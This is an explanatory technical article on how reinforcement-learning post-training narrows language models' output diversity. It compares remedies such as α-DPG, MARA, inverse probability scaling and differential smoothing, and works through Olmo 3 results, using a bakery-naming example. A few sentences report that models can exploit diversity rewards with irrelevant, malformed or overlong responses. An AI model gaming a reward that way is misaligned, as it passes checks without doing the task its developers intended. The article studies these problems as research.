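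Suppose two acceptable names each have a probability of 50 per cent, and a noisy training step is equally likely to move them to 60 and 40 or to 40 and 60. Each name's average probability is still 50 per cent, but the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 in both cases. The next batch is sampled from the changed model, so later steps don't tend to restore the original proportions. Huang and colleagues prove, under a condition on how entropy varies with the model's parameters, that a model trained repeatedly on its own samples loses entropy on average even if every sample earns the same reward.

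Their remedy is a conditional penalty, which compares the model's passing responses with the base model's passing responses. The ordinary KL penalty is 0.51 when the bakery model drops the two taken names, even though the verifier rejects those names. The conditional penalty is zero for the filtered distribution. It also avoids the infinite divergence, because it excludes failing responses from both sides of the comparison.

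In each batch, the method calculates how much more likely each passing response is than it was under the base model, then penalizes those whose likelihood has increased more than the average for passing responses. This requires at least two passing responses in a batch, so the method does nothing for problems the model rarely solves.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They compared an ordinary penalty with a conditional one that preserved about as much variety among correct answers. The conditional penalty gave higher accuracy. Training with no penalty did best on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on a much harder set.

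### One parameter for precision and coverage

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered distribution as the target and change the measure of distance. They use the α-divergences, a family with one parameter, α, between 0 and 1:

D = ( 1 − Σ model(y)^α · target(y)^(1−α) ) / ( α · (1 − α) )

As α approaches 0 this becomes the forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the reverse KL. In between it is finite, even for a model that sometimes fails. The opening example compared two extreme models of the bakery by both kinds of KL, and the α-divergences fill in the values between:

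| α | Unchanged base model | Always "Rising Loaf" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.51 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 5.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 0.74 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | infinite | 0.69 |

When α is below about 0.58, the base model counts as closer to the target, even though 40 per cent of its names are taken. Above that, the model that repeats one free name counts as closer. As α rises, the heaviest penalty shifts from missing good responses to producing failures.

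The training method, α-DPG, samples responses from the current model and gives each one the reward

min( (target(y) / model(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

A response that fails has a target of zero and gets −1. Suppose that training has already pushed "Rising Loaf" up to 0.80 and "Second Oven" down to 0.01:

| | Target | Current model | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
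| Rising Loaf | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.38 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Second Oven | 0.083 | 0.01 | 7.33 | 1.89 | 0.00 |
| Golden Crust (taken) | 0 | 0.05 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With α at 0.999, the reward is almost pass or fail. With α at 0, "Second Oven" earns a large bonus because the model produces it too rarely. If the model produces it half as often, the ratio of target to model doubles, which compensates for the response being sampled and rewarded less often. The cap of 10 prevents full compensation once a response is more than 11 times rarer than its target. Kruszewski and colleagues keep the cap because training without it is unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower.

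Calculating the target requires Z, the base model's pass rate on each problem. The researchers estimated Z during training from four responses per problem and found no clear benefit from instead using 128 responses drawn from the base model in advance.

### Training a theorem prover

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks whether a proof is correct. The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which has 7 billion parameters. They took 10,000 problems known to be solvable, set 200 aside for testing and trained on the rest for 200 steps, with 512 proofs per step.

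They then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem. Precision is the share of single attempts that succeed (pass@1), and coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct proof among the 256 (pass@256). The baselines were:

- GRPO without a KL penalty, and three similar reward-maximizing algorithms, RLOO, ReMax and GPG;
- GRPO with a strong KL penalty;
- GRPO with a bonus for correct proofs that the model considers unlikely;
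- pass@k training, which rewards a group of attempts if any of them succeeds.

| Training | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
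| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 |

Precision was highest at α = 0.997, and coverage was highest at α = 0.25. GRPO beat the base model by almost 15 points on a single attempt, but the base model overtook it at 16 attempts. A high α is therefore better for someone who can make only one attempt, and a low α is better for someone who can check hundreds.

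The gains in precision are large, but the differences in coverage among the highest-coverage models are small. The model trained with α = 0.25 solved seven test problems that the base model missed but failed on three that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Coverage fell by nine problems between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97, which suggests that individual training runs vary a good deal. GRPO solved 15 fewer problems than α-DPG at α = 0.25, which is more convincing evidence of a difference in coverage.

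The strong KL penalty preserved coverage, but the trained model remained far from the theoretical optimum. With β at 0.1, the formula for the pass rate gives over 99 per cent even for a problem that the base model solves once in 100 attempts, whereas the trained model's precision on the test problems was 60.7 per cent. The penalty therefore seems to have preserved variety mainly by slowing training down.

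### Problems that became unsolvable

Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the test problems by how often each model solved them. A problem is easy for a model if at least 80 per cent of the model's 256 proofs are correct, medium if 20 to 80 per cent are, hard if fewer are, and unsolved if none are.

With α = 0.999, 68 problems became easy, compared with 26 for α = 0.25. But the trained model could no longer solve 16 problems that the base model could, 14 of them hard. Only three problems were lost this way with α = 0.25, and three with GRPO under the strong KL penalty. The chart for GRPO without a penalty shows 24 such losses, but that count is doubtful because the chart's totals imply a coverage of 75.5 per cent instead of the reported 81.0.

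"Unsolved" here means that a correct proof has become too rare to appear in 256 attempts. The proofs themselves also became less varied. The entropy of the lemmas they used was 4.14 for the base model, 3.87 with α = 0.25 and 2.60 with GRPO. On one problem, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

These measures show that low values of α preserve more of the base model's variety. They don't show that the trained model keeps the correct proofs in their original proportions, which the target requires. The experiment also covers only one base model and one kind of task.

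### Mixed results for forward KL, and a case for replay

Results from other studies of mathematics training differ on whether forward or reverse KL works better. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that penalties based on forward KL and on the Jensen–Shannon divergence each improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests that forward KL kept the model's outputs more random than is useful for mathematics.

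Neither result directly tests the filtered target, because both studies measure distance from the base model with its wrong answers included. A forward-KL penalty measured this way discourages the trained model from dropping anything the base model produces. The bakery's filtered distribution would receive an infinite penalty because it never suggests "Golden Crust". Forward KL to the filtered distribution instead penalizes only the loss of names that pass.

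A developer can also train towards the filtered distribution by sampling responses from the base model, discarding those that fail and having the model imitate the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this method also minimizes forward KL to the target. But it wastes many samples on hard problems, and the model may memorize the proofs if the collection is fixed.

One advantage of stored solutions is that they continue to provide a training signal even when the model has almost stopped producing solutions of that kind, as *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) uses this by saving correct solutions from the base model and reusing them during reward training. On six mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, the method substantially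 reduced the forgetting of correct approaches. Because it selects solutions that differ in meaning, it may give unusual approaches more weight than the base model did.

### The base model's habits

Keeping the base model's proportions makes sense when they contain information that the verifier lacks. The business register would accept both "Second Oven" and "Xqzvb" as bakery names, but the base model almost never generates "Xqzvb", so it stays rare relative to other passing names after filtering. The looser the verifier, the more the result depends on the base model's probabilities.

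The same property preserves habits that nobody would choose. If the surgeon is male in nine out of ten of the base model's acceptable stories about a surgeon, the same will be true of the filtered model's stories. If earlier training made the base model repetitive, the filtered model will be repetitive too. The sampling rule therefore depends partly on the choice of base model.

Filtering also multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, 1/Z, so it cannot favour acceptable responses that the base model rarely gives over those it often gives. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, filtering raises the probability of a particular proof that it writes once in 5,000 attempts to one in five. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, an unusual proof becomes only 11 per cent more likely. Filtering therefore makes rare responses much more likely on hard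 problems, but only slightly more likely on easy, open-ended requests, where people are more likely to want variety. Lochab and colleagues propose a different rule that aims to give all correct responses equal probability.

Kruszewski and colleagues defend the target and attribute the loss of variety to the way training approximates it. They warn that their method gains variety partly by following the verifier less strictly. With α = 0.25, 38 per cent of single attempts failed, compared with 30 per cent for GRPO. A failed Lean proof does little harm, since the software rejects it. If the constraint were a rule against dangerous advice, the extra failures could hurt someone. A developer could keep checking responses after training, but would need a verifier that works on real users' requests.

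## Giving every response above a threshold equal probability

The filtered distribution makes "Rising Loaf" six times as likely as "Second Oven" because the base model does, although the baker could use either name. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) see this as a fault in the target itself. They propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward so that a perfectly trained model would give every response above a threshold the same probability.

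### How training sets the odds between two responses

With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal probability of a response is proportional to its base probability times e^(reward/β). Dividing this expression for response A by the same expression for response B gives the odds between them:

new(A) / new(B) = base(A) / base(B) × e^((reward(A) − reward(B)) / β)

Suppose a reward model scores the bakery name "Rising Loaf" 0.9 and "Flour & Salt" 0.8, and β is 0.001, a common setting. The gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of "Rising Loaf" over "Flour & Salt" by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, so in practice the model will never suggest "Flour & Salt".

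If two responses have equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and they keep their odds under the base model, whatever the value of β. With forward KL as the penalty, the best distribution has a different formula, but equally rewarded responses still keep their base odds.

When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which matters more. In one simulation, one answer had a reward of 1.0, and the other had a reward of 0.75 but was 6.7 times as likely under the base model. The formula predicts that the preference switches at a β of 0.25 / log 6.7, or about 0.13. The trained model did favour the more likely answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward answer at β = 0.10.

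### The altered reward

MARA uses the same formula to find the reward that would make two responses equally likely. It picks an anchor z, the acceptable response with the highest base probability. Another acceptable response y will match the anchor if

log base(y) + new reward(y) / β = log base(z) + reward(z) / β

Solving for the new reward gives

new reward(y) = reward(z) + β · (log base(z) − log base(y))

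Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. Each response above it gets the anchor's reward instead of its own, plus a bonus for being rarer than the anchor.

For the bakery, the anchor is "Rising Loaf". With a pass/fail reward and β at 0.5, the results are:

| | Base model | New reward | Ideal result, ordinary reward | Ideal result, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising Loaf | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.459 | 0.239 |
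| The Rising Loaf | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.229 | 0.239 |
| Flour & Salt | 0.10 | 1.55 | 0.153 | 0.239 |
| Second Oven | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.076 | 0.239 |
| Golden Crust (taken) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.052 | 0.027 |
| The Bakery (taken) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The four free names become equally likely, and each approaches one quarter as β shrinks. The bonus also shrinks, from 0.90 for "Second Oven" when β is 0.5 to 0.0018 when β is 0.001. A bonus that small is enough to change the ideal result, but it has only a weak effect compared with the random errors of real training.

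During training, nobody has a full list of acceptable responses, so MARA picks the anchor from the current batch. If the range of rewards isn't known in advance, MARA can also set the threshold from the batch, for example at an upper percentile of the rewards.

### Three tests of MARA

The October 2025 preprint *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes three experiments. In the first, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either number if the format was right. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give both numbers about equally often, and its format was correct as often as with the ordinary penalty.

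The second experiment used one reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests and another to score the quality of its responses to the 100 prompts that the NoveltyBench researchers wrote. The table also gives the number of functional classes in ten responses and the embedding diversity, which is the average distance between responses after a neural network turns each into a list of numbers.

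| Training | Quality | Classes in ten responses | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA had the highest quality and the most classes, but like every trained model, it had lower embedding diversity than the base model. The two diversity measures may disagree because an off-topic response increases embedding distance without being useful. The gains in classes are uncertain, since each count has a standard error of about 0.25. The proof that MARA makes acceptable responses equally likely covers the reverse-KL version, which gained only 0.13 classes over the base model.

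The third experiment used a model that writes molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding to a target protein, resemblance to known drugs and ease of synthesis. One task allowed any plausible synthesis, and the other allowed only amide couplings, a common type of reaction. Each method could have 10,000 molecules scored, and the measure was the number of different molecules above a cut-off. The comparison was with REINVENT, a leading algorithm for this kind of problem:

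| Task and cut-off | REINVENT | REINVENT with MARA |
|---|---|---|
| Any synthesis, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| Any synthesis, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| Amide couplings only, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| Amide couplings only, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more molecules than REINVENT, but part of this advantage depends on one of REINVENT's settings. On the hardest task, changing this setting raised REINVENT's result to 1,488, while MARA's best result across the three values tested was 1,404. MARA also didn't consistently find more kinds of molecule. On the easiest task, it found 59 structurally distinct groups, compared with REINVENT's 67.

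### Dividing the reward by how common an outcome is

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't need the base model's probabilities. It divides each response's reward by the share of the current batch that has the same outcome. Suppose a batch of eight contains "Rising Loaf" four times, "Flour & Salt" twice, "Second Oven" once and "Golden Crust" once:

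| | Times in batch | Reward for each | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising Loaf | 4 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 8 |
| Flour & Salt | 2 | 1 / 0.25 = 4 | 8 |
| Second Oven | 1 | 1 / 0.125 = 8 | 8 |
| Golden Crust (taken) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each free name now earns the same total, so being common no longer brings extra credit. In an idealized model of training, the score that determines outcome i's probability pᵢ changes at the rate

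rewardᵢ − pᵢ · (sum of the rewards of all outcomes)

This is zero when each outcome's probability is its share of the total reward. With a pass/fail reward, all acceptable outcomes are then equally likely.

With a graded reward, however, the method has no cutoff between good and bad responses. Suppose four good names score 0.9 each and 1,000 bad ones score 0.1 each. The good names have only 3.6 of the 103.6 points, so the model would offer a bad name about 97 per cent of the time. MARA's threshold prevents this because the ordinary formula still applies to responses below it.

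The main test was HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions, all known in advance. The table gives the percentage of these solutions that the trained model found. FlowRL is another method designed to match probabilities to rewards.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the results of interventions | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
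| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the method is sensitive to its settings. The 43.9 per cent for causal graphs was the best result from 15 combinations of batch size and a lower limit on the estimated share, which prevents extreme rewards. With the same limit, increasing the batch size from 16 to 32 reduced the result to 25.6 per cent, and increasing it to 64 raised the result to 42.2 per cent.

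The method also did well on the two molecule tasks. With any synthesis allowed and a cut-off of 0.80, it found 7,371 molecules to REINVENT's 5,695, and on amide couplings it found 1,478 to REINVENT's one. REINVENT had found 5,433 in the MARA experiment, which scored twice as many molecules, so the set-ups must have differed in other ways too. The two papers' results therefore don't show which remedy is better.

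### Differential smoothing

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, also raise the reward of rare responses, but only if they are correct. In the theoretical version, a correct response earns

1 − γ · log base(y)

where γ sets the size of the bonus. Putting this into the formula for the ideal result makes each correct response's probability proportional to its base probability raised to the power 1 − γ/β. The ratio γ/β therefore works as a dial. For the four free bakery names, it gives:

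| γ/β | Rising Loaf | The Rising Loaf | Flour & Salt | Second Oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base proportions) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1 (equal) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

When γ equals β, the bonus differs from MARA's only by a constant. A smaller γ gives proportions between equal and those of the base model, and a larger one favours the rarest names. In practice, Gai and colleagues use the current model's probability instead of the base model's, so the bonus shrinks as a response becomes more common. They also lower the reward for incorrect responses, and lower it more for rarer ones.

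On five mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing solved 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points more problems than GRPO on a single attempt, and 0.5 to 6.7 points more within 64 attempts. In a separate comparison with the base model, the two methods differed most with thousands of attempts. Within 8,192 attempts, GRPO solved 3.8 points fewer problems than the base model, while differential smoothing solved 1.6 points more. Between 16 and 128 attempts, GRPO was slightly ahead.

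Gai and colleagues also tested a simpler bonus that rewards randomness in all responses, right or wrong. Its effect depended on the average number of different correct solutions per problem:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in problems solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
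| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and there are often many ways to do so. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that variety helps most when a request has many good answers.

### Is the target wrong, or the training?

The two sides describe the same arithmetic differently. Removing the taken bakery names raises the probability of "Rising Loaf" by 20 percentage points and that of "Second Oven" by only 3.3, a pattern Gai and colleagues call a "reinforcement bias". But both names become 1.67 times as likely, which preserves the base model's proportions, as Kruszewski and colleagues want. Lochab and colleagues mention another method, LAD, which instead preserves the proportions of the model from the previous training step.

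Lochab and colleagues argue for equal probability, partly because it is robust. Suppose another shop registers one of the four free names before the model is updated. In the worst case, the name taken is the filtered distribution's most likely one, and that distribution loses half its acceptable replies, while the uniform rule loses a quarter. The advantage is limited to the worst case, because both rules lose a quarter on average if each name is equally likely to be taken.

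The second argument in the UCPO paper is that equal probability is optimal when training adds a small reward for randomness. This is only approximately true, because with any such reward the exact optimum leaves some probability on wrong answers, and a language model can write far more wrong answers than right ones. UCPO avoids this problem by penalizing uneven probabilities only among correct responses. On one competition mathematics benchmark, it raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points.

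Other researchers blame the training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that minimizing reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward response found, and *The Choice of Divergence* argues that using a different divergence is a neglected remedy. But GX-Chen and colleagues argue that reverse KL forces a model onto a single mode only when the model is too simple to represent the target, and that a flexible model can match a broad target with either forward or reverse KL.

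The experiment with 1 and 2 suggests that both sides are partly right. Both answers earned the same reward, so the target under the ordinary penalty keeps the base model's odds between them. Unless the base model almost never answered 2, this target doesn't explain a collapse to a single answer. It can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because it never favours the answer that the base model gives less often.

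*F-GRPO* (2026) adds evidence that the training matters. It gives less weight to updates on problems the model already solves often, without directly rewarding rare answers. With Qwen2.5-7B and eight responses per problem, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent.

A better target can also make training easier. An answer with a probability of 5 per cent, such as "Second Oven", is absent from most batches of eight, while an answer with a probability of one half is absent from only one in 256. Equal shares are therefore easier to maintain among a few acceptable answers, but this advantage disappears when there are thousands.

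Which proportions are best also depends on what users want and how many responses they see. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best probabilities when each user wants one particular answer and the model doesn't know which. Suppose 50 per cent of bakers want the rising loaf, 30 per cent "Flour & Salt" and 20 per cent "Second Oven". The chance that a baker sees the wanted idea is highest with these probabilities:

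| Names each baker sees | Rising loaf | Flour & Salt | Second Oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Giving every acceptable name equal probability is close to ideal when a baker looks at ten names, but not when the baker looks at two. The base model's proportions are useful here only if they reflect what users want.

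### How equal probability magnifies mistakes

A uniform rule needs a much stricter boundary than the filtered distribution. The business register would accept almost any of the nearly 12 million five-letter strings, so a truly uniform model would offer one of the four sensible names about once in three million replies. In practice, training can only reward what the model writes, so strings it never produces stay rare.

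Rare mistakes that do appear are a more realistic problem. Suppose the base model also produces ten offensive names, each with probability 0.001, and the judge wrongly accepts them all. The four good names still have a total probability of 0.60.

| Rule | Share of offensive names among accepted replies |
|---|---|
| Filtered distribution | 1.6% |
| Uniform over strings | 71% |

Filtering makes each offensive name 1.6 times as likely as before, and the uniform rule makes it 71 times as likely. About one in 13 batches of eight would contain an offensive name, so training would have regular opportunities to reward such names.

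Capping MARA's bonus greatly reduces this problem. If the bonus can raise a name's odds against the anchor at most tenfold, the share of offensive names falls from 71 to about 8 per cent. The four good names remain equally likely because none needs a factor above six. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) also caps its diversity reward and gives it only to correct answers. The paper warns that on hard problems a model can earn a diversity reward more easily than a correctness reward.

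*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that a model can also exploit diversity rewards with irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long responses. It therefore gives credit for diversity only if a response reaches a quality threshold set for each prompt. A bad response can still pass if the quality score overrates it.

A threshold taken from the batch is relative, like a quantilizer's percentile, so some bad responses pass it in a poor batch, and MARA trains the model to make them as likely as the good ones. If the batch mixes different requests, a single threshold also applies to scores that may not be comparable, since reward models usually learn only from comparisons between responses to the same request.

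Even with a perfect judge, MARA gives every acceptable string equal probability, so it favours ideas that can be worded in many ways. It also favours long answers. If every word in a story has one acceptable synonym, a 30-word version of an idea has 1,024 times as many wordings as a 20-word version.

### Equal probability for ideas

MARA's formula also works for functional classes if the base probability of each response is replaced by that of its whole class. For an acceptable response in class c, the reward becomes

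1 + β · (log base(most common class) − log base(c))

where base(c) is the total base probability of all acceptable responses in the class. In the bakery, the rising loaf has 0.45, "Flour & Salt" 0.10 and "Second Oven" 0.05. The two other names get bonuses of β · log 4.5 and β · log 9, and all three ideas become equally likely. Within the rising loaf's share, the two wordings keep their ratio of two to one.

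This is harder in practice because a language model can compute the probability of any string it writes, but not the total probability of all the ways to express an idea. A developer would have to estimate that total by sampling responses and having a judge assign each one to a class. A class that makes up 1 in 1,000 responses would appear only about once in 1,000 samples, so its bonus would be very uncertain.

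Inverse probability scaling already works on classes of responses when a program can identify each response's outcome. In one experiment, 35 paths through a grid led to one goal and seven led to another with the same reward. A policy trained with GRPO reached the first goal nearly every time, while one trained with inverse probability scaling reached both about equally often. The second policy still used only a few of the paths to each goal, which is harmless if users care only about the goal.

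*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a uniform rule over strategies for solving mathematics problems. A larger model from the same family sorts eight attempts at each problem by strategy, ignoring differences in notation or length. For example, factoring a quadratic equation and using the quadratic formula count as different strategies. Training then divides each attempt's credit by f^α, where f is the number of attempts with the same strategy and α is between 0 and 1.

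With α at 1, five correct solutions that use the formula earn as much credit in total as one would. As long as some attempts fail, this pushes the correct strategies towards equal shares. But GRPO measures credit relative to the batch average, so when all eight attempts are correct, each gets zero credit and dividing it changes nothing. The method therefore slows collapse but doesn't target equal probability. Inverse probability scaling still pushes towards equal shares in this case because it divides the rewards before GRPO compares them with the average.

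Hu and colleagues measured the share of problems solved within k attempts, averaged over all values of k up to a limit. With Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Test and limit | Untrained | GRPO | Rewarding rare strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics), 64 attempts | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| AIME, 256 attempts | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics, 64 attempts | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
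| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics, 256 attempts | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Medical cases, 256 attempts | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

The method beat GRPO in every row of the results table, but on Humanity's Last Exam its advantage over the untrained model disappeared at 256 attempts. The trained model also covered more of the strategies that human annotators had identified, so the gains didn't come only from the judge mistaking new wordings for new ideas.

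*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) defines strategies by grouping responses according to how training on one would affect the others, without asking a judge about meaning. For correct solutions to MATH-500 problems, these groups broadly matched the solution methods that a language model identified. The definition can therefore capture real differences between proofs or calculations, but stories and shop names may not divide as neatly.

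## How much lost variety was unacceptable output: Olmo 3 and teaching materials

When post-training makes a model's responses less varied, users lose useful choice only if some of the missing responses were good. Effective semantic diversity doesn't show whether they were, because fewer errors can raise it even while the good responses become more alike.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, therefore compare the correct responses from before and after training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy, or checkpoint, after every stage of post-training. The study covers 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, and 15 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, summarizing and story writing. Each checkpoint wrote 16 responses to every prompt.

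### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The researchers measured variety mainly by embedding diversity, as in the tests of MARA. Here, embedding diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 responses to a prompt, and 0 means no variety.

The checkpoints follow three routes from the same base model:

- **Think.** The model imitates about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and finally reinforcement learning.
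- **Instruct.** Training starts from the Think model after its imitation stage and has it imitate about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- **RL-Zero.** Six models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much of the base model's variety was left after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
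|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | 93% |

Most of the variety was lost before reinforcement learning, so the altered rewards and penalties described in the last two sections would have prevented little of the loss. One exception was GSM8K, the arithmetic test, on which the Instruct model lost 37 per cent of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning.

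Karouzos and colleagues link the timing of the loss to the training data. Two related teacher models tend to answer alike, and when training moved on to broader sources, variety rose from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct examples also leave out the reasoning steps. Both routes finished at about the same level, so broader data didn't help in the end.

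All the models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although 1.0 is recommended for the base model. The lower temperature reduced the base model's variety by about 11 per cent, far too little to explain the gap. The researchers report this check only for the base model, so it doesn't show how much variety a higher temperature would restore to the trained models. *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) reports that in tests on translation and summaries, variety generally rose with temperature but quality fell sharply above 1.0. It also cites earlier evidence that a higher temperature mainly varies the wording.

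Larger models may lose more variety in post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions in two families, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. As size increased, the base models' stories became more varied and the post-trained models' stories less so. The comparison includes both good and bad stories, so it doesn't show whether larger models also lose more of their good ones.

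### Variety lost with errors and variety lost among correct answers

Six of the 15 tasks have a verifier. GSM8K and two sets of MATH problems have known answers, HumanEval and MBPP are programming tasks with tests, and IFEval gives instructions about format that a program can check. For these tasks, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice, once among all 16 responses and once among the correct ones only. The second measure needs at least two correct responses to a prompt. The share of the loss that persists among correct responses is then

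(fall in variety among correct responses) / (fall in variety among all responses)

On GSM8K, for example, the average distance between all responses fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct responses it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70 per cent of the loss therefore remains when incorrect responses are excluded, and the other 30 per cent came from losing incorrect responses.

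The next table applies this formula to the averages that the study publishes. The last column gives the shares stated in the paper's text.

| Task | All responses, base to Think | Correct responses, base to Think | Share that persists, Think | Share that persists, Instruct | Share in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.196 | 0.333 to 0.187 | 95% | 91% | 83.4% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.062 | 0.119 to 0.059 | 71% | 70% | 57–64% |
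| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.122 | 0.145 to 0.091 | 71% | 60% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.051 | 0.135 to 0.050 | 70% | 65% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.089 | 0.196 to 0.064 | 65% | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.117 | 0.123 to 0.110 | 4% | 10% | under 10% |

The stated shares are mostly lower than the averages imply. Averaging per-prompt shares could explain some of the difference, but the gap for MBPP is probably too wide for that. Since 38 and 62 add up to 100, the text may instead give the share that disappeared with incorrect programs. By either set of figures, training did more than remove errors on most of these tasks.

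The two extreme results need the most caution. IFEval's verifier checks only whether a response follows the formatting instructions, so a rambling answer of the right length passes. Some of the variety that training removed from "correct" responses may therefore have been bad writing. A stricter boundary would probably lower the share of lost variety that counts as acceptable.

HumanEval has the opposite problem. In 16 attempts, the base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems, so its figure for correct programs comes from at most 23 problems, probably the easiest ones. The Think model solved 157. Because the two figures cover different sets of problems, the small drop between them is weak evidence of whether training narrowed the choice of correct programs.

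MBPP gives a better comparison because the base and Think models solved similar shares of its problems in 16 attempts, 54 and 58 per cent respectively. The researchers also compared the structure of correct programs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). On MBPP, the correct programs did become more alike, with the average difference falling from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct.

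This loss of variety does little harm to someone who needs one right answer. Karouzos and colleagues argue that it also weakens majority voting, in which a model answers a question 16 times and its most common answer is taken as final. Voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent. It raised the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but that model was already right 93 per cent of the time.

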